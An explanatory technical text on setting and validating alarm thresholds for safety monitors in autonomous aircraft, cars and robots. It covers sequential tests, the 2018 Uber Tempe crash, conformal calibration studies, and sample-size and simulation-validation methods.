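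Receivers can detect a faulty satellite signal by checking whether the signals agree. In a simplified model, the measured disagreement equals the position error caused by the fault plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose engineers allocate a quarter of the continuity budget, or 2 in a million, to false alarms, and the receiver makes one independent check every 15 seconds. The alarm threshold must then be $4.75\sigma$.

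The integrity budget determines how large an error this alarm can reliably detect. If a fault occurs in one approach in 10,000 (another illustrative figure), the alarm may miss at most one fault in 500. An error as large as the alert limit $A$ must therefore be at least $2.88\sigma$ above the alarm threshold:

$$4.75\sigma+2.88\sigma\le A.$$

With an alert limit of 35 m, $\sigma$ can be at most 4.6 m. If $\sigma$ is larger, no threshold satisfies both budgets, and the crew must use another type of approach. Engineers therefore cannot compensate for a poor sensor by accepting more misses or more false alarms. The budgets are still a matter of judgment, but operators can compare them with actual error rates.

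The same calculation can be applied to an alarm on the taxiing aircraft that compares the network's position estimate with GPS. To detect a 2 m error within the same limits on false alarms and misses, the difference between the two positions would need a standard deviation of no more than 0.26 m. A taxiing aircraft could accept looser limits, such as one false alarm in 1,000 checks and 1% misses. But with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the smallest error a single check could detect within those limits would be 2.8 m. The software therefore has to combine several checks to detect a 2 m error reliably.

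### Persistence and hysteresis

A persistence rule requires a warning to last or recur before the system acts. The illustrative monitor flags 90% of dangerous moments and 5% of safe ones. If its errors are independent, three successive checks give the following results.

| Rule | False alarms | Dangers detected |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 5% | 90% |
| Two flags out of three | 0.7% | 97% |
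| Three flags out of three | 0.01% | 73% |

A two-out-of-three rule is better than a single check on both counts, but it takes longer. With a check every 0.2 s, waiting for two more checks adds 0.4 s to the reaction delay and 4 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s. The improvement is also much smaller if one shadow affects all three images.

The software also needs a rule for ending a mitigation action. If the aircraft speeds up as soon as the risk falls below the trigger threshold, it may brake and accelerate repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, using a lower threshold for ending the action than for starting it. For example, an aircraft might slow down when the risk of an excursion reaches 3% and resume normal speed only when the risk falls below 1%. Similarly, under AIAA's guidance for satellites, an operator who acts at a risk of 1 in 10,000 should choose a maneuver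 that reduces the risk to 3 in a million or less, which leaves a margin if new tracking data raise the estimate.

For the aircraft, the lower threshold must apply to the risk at normal speed. Slowing down reduces the risk, so software that checked only the current risk could end the slowdown while the risk at normal speed was still above the threshold.

### Wald's sequential test

A rule that requires three flags in a row wastes evidence, because one image without a flag resets the count. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that keeps a running total instead. For each observation $x_i$, the software compares how probable it is in an unsafe situation and in a safe one, and adds the logarithm of the ratio:

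$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\Pr(x_i\mid\text{unsafe})}{\Pr(x_i\mid\text{safe})}.$$

Engineers choose an acceptable false-alarm probability $\alpha$ and miss probability $\beta$. The software then triggers the mitigation action if

$$\Lambda_n\ge\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},$$

and treats the situation as safe if

$$\Lambda_n\le\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Between these limits, it waits for another observation. Engineers have to state two error rates but no losses.

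With $\alpha=0.1\%$ and $\beta=1\%$, the limits are 6.9 and −4.6. For the same monitor, a flag adds $\ln(0.90/0.05)$, or 2.9, to the total, and an image without a flag subtracts 2.3. Three flags in a row trigger the action. After two flags, an image without one, and two more flags, the total is 9.3, so the action starts at the fifth image. A rule that required three flags in a row could not act before the sixth image.

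Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether the situation is safe or unsafe. The proof assumes independent observations. If a shadow stays in view, the test counts each observation of it as new evidence and can raise a false alarm. The test also assumes that the situation does not change. When an aircraft starts to drift after a long safe period, the accumulated evidence of safety delays the alarm. A variant, the cumulative sum test, avoids this delay by never letting the running total of evidence for danger fall below zero.

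Neither version has a deadline. The total can still be between the limits when the aircraft reaches the last point where it can stop safely, so the contingency manager needs a separate rule to brake there.

### One second in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes a delay that Uber called action suppression. When the software detected an emergency that required very hard or sudden braking, it waited one second before responding, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the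 delay began.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized the emergency 1.2 s before impact, when the car was traveling at 43 mph, and the delay lasted for the next second. With 0.2 s left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

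Another rule also contributed by allowing hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible within the software's braking limits. Without the delay, the software would have sounded the alert and started the gradual slowdown a second earlier. The board identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of a cell phone. It also found that the rule against braking merely to soften a crash had increased the risk. Uber later changed that rule and made the software keep an object's movement history when the object is reclassified.

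The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Immediate braking at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. If the software had also applied its limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph.

Earlier, with 3.9 s left, the car was 74 m from the point of impact and needed about 42 m to stop, even with the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It could have checked for a second, traveled another 20 m, and still stopped in time. A persistence rule should therefore allow a delay only while the car has more distance left than it needs to stop.

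## Setting the threshold from recorded unsafe cases

In conformal calibration, engineers set the threshold from the scores that their software gave to recorded unsafe cases. Unlike Wald's test and the landing budgets, this method limits the miss rate without requiring the right statistical model of the measurements. The limit holds even if the score is a badly calibrated probability, or not a probability at all.

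### The rule and its proof

Suppose the software gives every situation a safety score, and situations that look safer get higher scores. For the taxiing aircraft, the score could be the computed probability of staying within 2 m of the centerline. To keep the miss rate at or below $\varepsilon$, engineers take four steps:

1. Collect $n$ unsafe cases and note the score of each one while there was still time to act.
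2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Let $k$ be the whole part of $\varepsilon(n+1)$.
4. Alert whenever a new score is at or below the $(n+1-k)$-th smallest recorded score.

The proof rests on one assumption, called exchangeability: the recorded unsafe cases and the next one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent cases from the same conditions satisfy it. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The system misses the new case only if its score is above the threshold, which puts it in one of the top $k$ places. If no two scores are equal,

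$$\Pr(\text{miss}\mid\text{unsafe})=\frac{k}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

Ties can only reduce misses, because a score equal to the threshold triggers an alert. The proof uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 0.9 doesn't have to mean a 90% probability.

Setting a threshold for a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 unsafe cases. With fewer, $k$ is zero and the rule gives no threshold, so the system would have to alert all the time. With exactly 19, $k=1$ and the threshold is the highest score, the most cautious choice possible. If glare once made the software give an aircraft a 99.5% chance of safety just before it crossed the limit, the system must alert at every score up to 99.5%. With 99 cases, $k=5$ and the threshold is the 95th smallest score, so four such misleading scores can lie above it.

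The method also works for diluted collision probabilities. When the position uncertainty is 100 times the combined radius, a threshold set from simulated direct hits for a 5% miss rate would be about 1 in 400,000, well below the usual 1 in 10,000. The operator would have to maneuver more often.

### Driver warnings and robotic grasping

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this method that they first released in 2021. Its bound, $\varepsilon+1/(n+1)$, is slightly looser. They recommend about 30 unsafe cases for a 5% miss rate.

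The driver-warning system used an existing program to predict the paths of nearby vehicles. Its score was the predicted distance to another vehicle, adjusted so that vehicles along the car's direction of travel counted as closer. The team tested it on recorded drives from two public collections, using roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration. Because paths within a scene are related, the team used only one path from each scene. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the bound, and on one collection the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

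In the grasping test, a neural network estimated the probability that a robot would pick up and move an object successfully. With a 5% target, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms for 11% of successful ones. With a 10% target, it missed 10% of failed grasps and raised false alarms for 4% of successful ones.

The team then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The miss rate still met its target, but only because the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases. Conformal calibration can therefore limit misses even with a weak proxy, but it can't prevent false alarms, which depend on how well the score separates safe cases from unsafe ones.

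### One score per taxi run

A taxiing aircraft takes many images of the same shadow, so 100 bad frames from one run are not 100 exchangeable cases. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) solves this by taking one score from each run, at the first moment when the network's error exceeded 1.3 m or 7°. Correlations among the other images do not matter if the alarm catches that moment often enough, because an earlier alert can only reduce misses.

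They trained a network on 40,000 images of clear mornings, then simulated an aircraft taxiing in weather that could turn bad during a run. The score measured how much each new image differed from the training images, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibrating on 100 runs, they tested the system on 900 more. The miss rate stayed within its bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero with a 5% tolerance. With a 10% tolerance, no aircraft exceeded the simulation's limit of 6 m from the centerline. More than 80% of the runs the system stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. Many of the remaining stops were unnecessary, but not all of them counted as false alarms, because the network's estimate could be badly wrong without the aircraft leaving the runway.

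### Learning from a person who says stop

Some dangers are easier to recognize than to define, so *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) has a person watch simulated robot runs and stop any that look unsafe. The software records the robot's state at each stop. To score a new state, it takes the squared distance to the nearest recorded unsafe state and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means the new state resembles the unsafe ones.

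Engineers normally have to reserve some unsafe cases for calibration and train the score on the rest. Feldman's team proved that, with this type of score, engineers can use the same cases for both. They compare each unsafe state with the others and set the threshold from the results. With 25 cases, they can therefore guarantee a miss rate as low as 1 in 26, or 3.8%. When they reserved ten cases to calibrate other classifiers, the lowest miss rate they could guarantee was 1 in 11, or 9.1%.

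The main test used a simulated quadcopter (a four-rotor drone) whose planning software did not know about the obstacles in a room. Each unsafe run ended in a collision rather than being stopped by a person. The experiment was repeated 20 times, each time with 25 new unsafe trajectories, and each resulting alarm was tested on 500 trajectories. The average rate of unsafe runs without a warning stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. Using both safe and unsafe states caused fewer false alarms than using either alone, and among the other classifiers only a random forest did about as well. In a second test, a person stopped 45 of 200 simulated flights because they seemed likely to miss a gate. An alarm based on the drone's camera images also met its targets for the rate of missed warnings on average.

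Under this guarantee, an alert at the moment of failure counts as a hit, even if it comes too late to help. Engineers can avoid this by recording the score from shortly before the failure. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) did so in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, for test pilots who need to know when to abort a maneuver. They simulated aircraft with uncertain handling, recorded 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and calibrated on the state 0.25 s before each violation. Across ten such datasets, each tested on 500 trajectories, the average miss rate stayed below the target. A pilot can do very little in 0.25 s, but engineers could use the same method with a longer warning. A simpler score, the predicted acceleration itself, caused fewer false alarms than the learned one, so it is the better choice when engineers can write down the limit.

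The display in this study shows the pilot a conformal p-value. If $m$ of the $n$ recorded unsafe cases scored at least as high as the current situation, the p-value is $(m+1)/(n+1)$, and the system alerts when it exceeds $\varepsilon$. The p-value measures how typical the situation is of unsafe cases. The risk of an accident also depends on how common such cases are, so a p-value of 30% does not mean a 30% risk. To check the alarm against a risk budget, engineers multiply the miss rate by the share of runs that become unsafe.

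### Robot monitors that limit false alarms instead

Several recent monitors for robots with learned controllers use conformal calibration with successful runs instead of unsafe ones, which limits false alarms but not misses. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use successful runs because causing failures can endanger a robot and its surroundings, and because robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all. Their monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the camera images are unfamiliar and the controller's planned actions are also highly uncertain.

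*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on failed runs too, but still set its thresholds on successful ones. The monitor evaluates the current image, predicts the result of the next planned actions, and raises an alarm if either looks bad. In simulated tasks with a controller called OpenVLA, its first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 81% for FIPER, counting a missed failure as 100%. FIPER was slightly more accurate, at 81% against 77%, where accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without a false alarm. Requiring two signs of trouble makes an alarm more selective but can delay it. Accepting either sign can increase false alarms. If each threshold allows them in 5% of successful runs, the combined rate can reach 10%.

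For the taxiing aircraft, missing an unsafe case is worse than stopping unnecessarily, so unsafe cases are the better basis for the threshold. Engineers can then measure false alarms separately on safe runs.

### An average over cases and over records

A 5% miss rate is an average over all unsafe cases, so the rate in rain can be much higher. Engineers can set a separate threshold for rain, but they need at least 19 unsafe cases in rain to do so. Misses can also cluster. Luo's team notes that clustering matters little to a driver who may face one collision in a lifetime, but much more to the operator of a large fleet.

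The guarantee is also an average over the sets of records that engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set of 19 cases can produce a poor threshold. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is 14% with 19 cases and 2.5% with 99. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the measured miss rate at a 4% target had a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, partly because each test had a limited number of unsafe cases. They nevertheless consider the variation in their tests very low.

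An engineer may want 95% confidence that one particular threshold misses no more than 5% of unsafe cases. This takes 59 recorded unsafe cases if the threshold is the highest recorded score, about three times as many as the average guarantee requires. Luo and colleagues use a general inequality that would require about 600 cases, which makes the difference seem much larger.

### When operation differs from the record

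If one unsafe case in ten is of a kind missing from the record, and the alarm misses all of these and 5% of the rest, the miss rate rises to 14.5%. Sinha and colleagues prove that the miss rate can exceed the guaranteed rate by at most the total variation distance between recorded and operational cases, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. In this example, this distance would be 10 percentage points. Engineers can rarely measure it for camera images.

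In the drone tests, Feldman and colleagues varied how often flights started on each side of the room, which changed which obstacles the drone hit. The miss rate stayed near its 5% target as long as the record contained collisions from both sides, even when the proportion from each side changed a lot. When the record contained collisions from only one side, misses rose sharply as flights from the other side became more common. A record should therefore cover every known type of failure, even if the proportions are only roughly right.

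Acting on the alarm can also change which unsafe cases occur. In the same room, 52% of the original flights ended in a collision. When the planner avoided states that would trigger an alarm, 30% to 32% still ended in one. The drone now hit obstacles in places the alarm did not cover, often at their corners. A different design left the planner unchanged until the alarm detected danger on the planned path, then steered toward a recorded safe flight. This reduced collisions to 14%. If every alert had prevented a collision, the 10% miss rate used here would have left a collision rate of about 5%.

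Sinha's team avoided the problem by recording calibration runs with the fallback already in place. The simulator supplied the aircraft's true position, and the aircraft braked as soon as the network's error became too large. The aircraft therefore operated the same way in the recorded cases as in the later tests.

### Simulated failures and real ones

Engineers usually have to simulate unsafe cases because real ones are rare and costly, but simulated failures may be easier to detect. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors for a physical robot, trained on at most 11 failed attempts at one task and 14 at another. Their detection scores were 0.70 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitors trained on simulated sets of the same size typically scored 0.86 to 1.00, so the shortage of data does not explain the difference.

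The researchers attribute this to how the runs ended. A simulated robot kept failing until time ran out, so about 65% of the images from a failed run came after the failure began. A human operator stopped the real robot within about two seconds, so only 9% to 14% of its images from failed runs came after that point. A threshold based on long, obvious simulated failures could miss the early signs that matter in operation.

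### Recalibrating, reweighting and adapting

The simplest way to restore the guarantee is to collect new unsafe cases in the new conditions. Sinha's 100 calibration runs took far less work than another 40,000 training images would have. However, the aircraft has no guarantee until the new record is ready.

Another approach is to add examples of likely changes to the data in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) added runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the data for a robot monitor. This improved detection in simulation and on a real arm, but it does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change in other ways. In one real-arm test, a score combining missed failures and false alarms (1 is perfect) rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73.

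Luo and colleagues left methods for changing conditions to future work. In weighted conformal calibration, engineers give more weight to recorded cases from conditions that have become more common. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded unsafe cases happened in rain, but half of unsafe cases now happen in rain. Each rain case gets a weight of 5 and each clear-weather case a weight of 0.56. By a standard formula, the 100 cases then provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. In rain, a 5% miss rate would again require the highest recorded score as the threshold. Engineers also have to know the new proportions, and weighting can't account for a type of failure that is missing from the record.

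Adaptive versions adjust the threshold during operation. After each unsafe case, the software changes its working tolerance $\varepsilon_t$:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With a 5% target, one miss lowers the tolerance as much as 19 hits raise it. Over a long period, the average miss rate approaches the target even if conditions keep changing. But this gives no guarantee for the next case, and the software can correct itself only after real misses. It also has to know which alerts were justified, and once an aircraft has braked, nobody can be sure that it would otherwise have crossed the limit.

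## Validating the measure, the threshold and the action

An alarm can catch 95% of unsafe cases and still prevent few accidents, for instance if the aircraft cannot stop in time. Engineers therefore have to check three things separately: whether the computed probabilities match what happens, whether the trigger threshold separates unsafe situations from safe ones, and whether fewer aircraft leave the runway when the mitigation action is switched on. A system can fail one check and pass another. For example, software that always reports double the true risk is badly calibrated, but it still ranks situations correctly, so a well-chosen threshold can work.

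### Comparing probabilities with outcomes

Engineers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into groups, such as all those between 25% and 35%, and plot each group's average forecast against the share of cases in that group in which the event occurred. If the probabilities are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

Suppose the software gave 400 separate taxis a 30% risk of crossing the 2 m limit, and 180 of them (45%) crossed it. Chance alone would rarely move the observed share more than about 4.5 percentage points from 30%, so the software clearly underestimates the risk. But if it gave 400 taxis a risk of 0.1%, engineers should expect 0.4 crossings on average, and they would learn almost nothing about the estimate's accuracy from seeing none or one. A reliability diagram can check a 30% trigger threshold fairly easily, but not the very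 low risks at which a good system operates most of the time.

Forecasts from the same taxi are related, so using only one from each taxi is safer. Engineers also need separate diagrams for good and dim light, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a combined diagram.

Calibration alone is not enough. If 2% of taxis cross the limit, software that reports 2% every time is perfectly calibrated and useless as an alarm. A proper score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

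$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Lower values are better, and reporting $q=p$ gives the lowest value, so exaggerating or understating the risk never helps. The last term is small when the true probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the measure favors software that uses its information to separate safe cases from unsafe ones.

The Brier score penalizes errors about rare events too lightly. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, reporting zero worsens the expected score by only one millionth. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It suits rare hazards better because a forecast of zero for an event that then occurs scores minus infinity, although a single event that was forecast as very unlikely can dominate the result. The sum of the logarithmic scores is the log-likelihood, which engineers can use to compare two models on the same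 data.

### ReSonAte's 608 simulated drives

Hartsell and colleagues made such a comparison for ReSonAte, which computes a collision rate from a bow-tie diagram. They simulated one-minute drives in varying cloud, rain and standing water, and added faults such as blurred cameras, overbright images and pictures with 15% to 30% of their area blacked out. For each of 608 drives, they took ReSonAte's average collision rate $\lambda$ and calculated the probability of the number of collisions $k$ that occurred:

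$$\Pr(k)=\frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

They then repeated the calculation with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over all drives. The log-likelihood was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the fixed rate, so ReSonAte fit the data better.

Two hypothetical drives show how such a difference arises. In the first, the software estimates a rate of 1.5 and two collisions occur. Its estimate gave that outcome a probability of 25%, compared with 15% under the fixed rate, so the software gains 0.51 points. In the second, the software estimates a rate of 2.5 and only one collision occurs. Its estimate gave that outcome a probability of 21%, compared with 36% under the fixed rate, so the software loses 0.57 points.

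The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is a difference of logarithms. The ratio is $e^{30.9}$, or about 26 trillion. Spread over 608 drives, this means that ReSonAte gave the actual outcome a probability only about 5% higher per drive, on average, than the fixed rate did. The comparison also favored the fixed rate, because the team calculated that rate from the same collisions it was then used to predict. On the other hand, the team describes only 46 different scenes, a few of which it had also used to estimate how well the barriers work. The drives therefore repeat many scenes and may overlap with the data behind the model.

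When the team grouped the drives, the estimates were close to the observed numbers up to about one collision a minute and too high above that. Overestimates in that range do little harm, because a car should already have stopped if its estimated collision rate is that high.

A bigger gap is that the test doesn't check whether the risk figure rises before a crash. It compares the average rate over a minute with the collisions in the same minute, so a figure that rose only afterwards would score just as well. To test a warning, engineers have to score forecasts made while braking could still help.

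The result is also weak evidence about rare events. At 0.829 collisions a minute, the simulated car crashes about every 72 seconds. A target of one collision per million hours (an illustrative figure) is about 50 million times lower. ReSonAte would estimate a rate that low by multiplying small failure probabilities. But a shared fault that disables both barriers once in 10,000 encounters could account for most of the true risk and never appear in 608 drives. Hartsell's team notes that collisions were common because the systems were prototypes, and that a finished product would fail mainly through rare combinations of faults and conditions.

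### How the 30% rule sorts safe and unsafe moments

Asaadi and colleagues tested their taxiing model mainly as a classifier. They applied the 30% rule to each image and compared the result with the true position. They did the same for the neural network's own estimate, which counted as an alarm when it reached 2 m. The results below are converted from their sensitivity and specificity.

| Test condition | Violations caught: network | Violations caught: model | False alarms: network | False alarms: model |
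|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The last two rows come from a differently trained network, which almost always placed the aircraft inside the limit. Asaadi's team suspects that the network's estimates were biased in those conditions. If so, lowering the alarm threshold on the estimate, for example from 2 m to 1.5 m, might fix part of the problem. A fair comparison would try every threshold for both methods and plot the share of violations caught against the share of false alarms, which is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The last two rows use only one threshold for each method, so they show that the 30% rule catches far more violations than the 2 m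 rule, but not that the model makes better use of the images. This doubt doesn't apply to the first three rows, where the model missed no violations and raised no false alarms.

The percentages are reported without the number of violations, so it is hard to judge how much a perfect score shows. If a row contained 50 independent violations and all of them were caught, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). Consecutive images are very similar, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of images.

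The 20% of violations that the model missed at 11:45 a.m. could reflect late alarms or missing ones, so engineers should score whole crossings instead of single images. A crossing that lasts three seconds produces nine checks. If the model misses the first two and catches the rest, the alarm is about 0.7 s late, and an aircraft moving at 5 m/s travels another 3.3 m before it sounds. If the model misses every check in one crossing out of five, some aircraft get no warning.

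If the aircraft is beyond the limit in 5% of moments under the overcast midday sky (again an illustrative figure), the model raises a correct alarm in about 5% of all moments and a false alarm in 19%, so only about one alarm in five is correct.

### From one check to one hour

A false alarm rate that is low per check can still be too high in operation. With a check every 0.33 s, there are about 10,900 checks in an hour. If the checks are independent, a 0.1% rate per check gives about 11 false alarms an hour and a 66% chance of at least one during a six-minute taxi. Limiting false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would require a rate of about 1 in 11 million checks.

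False flags that come in clusters cause fewer interruptions than isolated ones. If one shadow typically causes ten false flags in a row, the same 0.1% rate amounts to about one interruption an hour. Engineers should therefore count interruptions on complete runs instead of extrapolating from the error rate on single images. At the 20% rate in the overcast midday result, about 2,200 checks an hour would be flagged. Even if those flags were clustered, an aircraft that stopped for them would rarely finish taxiing without an interruption.

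### How many cases are enough

Suppose a system has a failure probability of $p$ per case. The chance that $n$ independent cases all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability is below $p$, engineers need enough successes to make such a clean record unlikely, with a chance of at most 5%, if the true value were $p$ or higher:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

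| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Engineers measure a miss rate on unsafe situations. If a threshold catches all 299 unsafe situations in a test, the result supports a miss rate below 1%. With one miss, the same claim requires 473 situations. If the aircraft crosses the limit once in 1,000 taxis, collecting 299 crossings takes about 299,000 taxis, so engineers have to simulate most of the crossings or provoke them on a closed runway.

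For an accident rate, each case is a whole operation, such as one taxi. To support a target of one excursion in a million taxis, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each taxi 20 times a day would have to operate for about four years with no excursions and no software changes. The conservative Bayesian method can reduce the number of taxis needed if engineers have other evidence of safety. All these figures assume that the cases resemble future operation.

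### A proposal based on Hoeffding's inequality

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate for neural networks such as the pedestrian detector in an automatic brake. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the disturbances the network must withstand, such as glare or scratches on the lens. The developer would then draw a random sample of images, disturb each one many times, and each time record the highest confidence the network gives to a wrong answer. The developer would fit a bell curve to each image's values to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error, average these estimates over all images, and add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

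The inequality applies to any independent values between 0 and 1. If $n$ of them have an average of $\hat p$, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the true average is at most

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Levy and Perl use the example of a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but do not give the result. Even if the estimated failure rate is zero, the margin alone must be no larger than the permitted probability $\delta$, so

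$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}=\frac{4.6}{2\times10^{-18}}\approx2.3\times10^{18}.$$

A computer processing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years to run the tests that Hoeffding's inequality requires, even if it tested each image only once. The number is so large because the inequality uses only the range of the values, and so allows for as much variation as in coin tosses. If each test simply passes or fails and none fails, the exact calculation requires 4.6 billion cases, 500 million times fewer. To show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a modest target, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 cases and the exact calculation requires 299.

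Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and could lead developers to abandon networks that are safe enough. But its margin covers only the choice of images, and some of the method's other errors could make a network look safer than it is. One such error comes from fitting a bell curve to the values. In a test with typing errors in text, where the values did not follow a bell curve, the method estimated 94.44% robustness when the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it would never count a pedestrian whom the network overlooks in a perfectly clear image.

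Their target is also a rate per hour, whereas the test produces a probability per disturbed image, so developers would need to know how often each disturbance occurs. Levy and Perl include weights for these frequencies but report no measured values, and their braking example outlines the method without testing it on a real system. The most useful part of the proposal is that an authority, rather than the developer, decides publicly how much risk is acceptable before the developer measures anything.

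### Testing with the action switched on

The tests described so far check only whether the software judges a situation correctly. To find out whether it makes the aircraft safer, engineers must run a closed-loop test, in which the software is allowed to act. A simulator can repeat the same taxiing run with and without the action, keeping the weather and faults the same.

As an illustration, suppose we simulate 1,000 aircraft taxi runs, each with and without the action. The aircraft leaves the runway in 40 runs without the action and in 7 with it, and 5 runs are in both groups. The action then prevented 35 excursions and caused 2. Comparing only the totals would miss those 2, which deserve separate study because they may reveal a flaw in the action itself, such as braking hard on a wet surface while turning.

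When the action is a handover to a person, the test has to include the person. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that drivers can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. An aircraft at 5 m/s covers 175 m in that time. A test that ends when the person touches the controls would therefore record a success far too early.

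Fault injection means causing failures on purpose, for example by blurring or delaying camera images or cutting off GPS. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might activate it. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers would start the backup at many combinations of speed, heading, offset and runway surface, not just from the middle of the runway. But artificial faults, like simulated robot failures, can be easier to detect than real ones. In Hartsell's simulation, the detectors for blurred and blocked cameras were 97% to 99% accurate overall, but dried mud on a lens looks different from a black patch on an image.

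Fault injection shows how the system copes with a fault but not how often the fault will occur. To estimate an accident rate, engineers can simulate rare conditions more often than they really happen and then correct for this. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability in the simulation, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ ends in an accident}],$$

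where the last factor is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling.

Suppose severe glare affects one taxi in 1,000, but engineers include it in 1,000 of 2,000 simulated taxis. If 30 of the glare runs and none of the others end in an excursion, each excursion gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated rate is 30 × 0.002/2,000, which is 3 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about a million runs to produce 30 excursions in glare.

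The method is efficient only for the dangers that engineers thought of. The 1,000 ordinary runs without an excursion are still consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, a hundred times the estimated contribution from glare. The estimate's accuracy also depends on the assumed frequency of glare, because doubling that frequency doubles the estimate.

In shadow operation, the software runs on a real aircraft and records what it would have done while a pilot or an established system stays in control. NASA's drone team began its test flights this way. Shadow operation is the best source of realistic false alarm rates. For example, 1,000 hours without a false alarm show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours. Shadow operation is less useful for finding misses, because a competent pilot keeps the aircraft out of the positions that a network making errors would steer it into.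 It also provides no evidence that the action works.

### When the simulator is wrong

Most of the evidence for the systems described here comes from simulators, and a difference between simulated and real images can invalidate every number derived from the simulated ones. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how sensitive a network can be, using a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. The system's networks are much like TaxiNet, and all the images came from one flight simulator, one aircraft type and one runway.

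A network trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error (offset and heading combined) of 3.3 in the afternoon and 69 at night. A network trained on images from all conditions, including night, had errors of 2.7 to 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. These increases came from a change of lighting within the same simulator, and images from a real camera also vary with dirt, vibration and worn paint.

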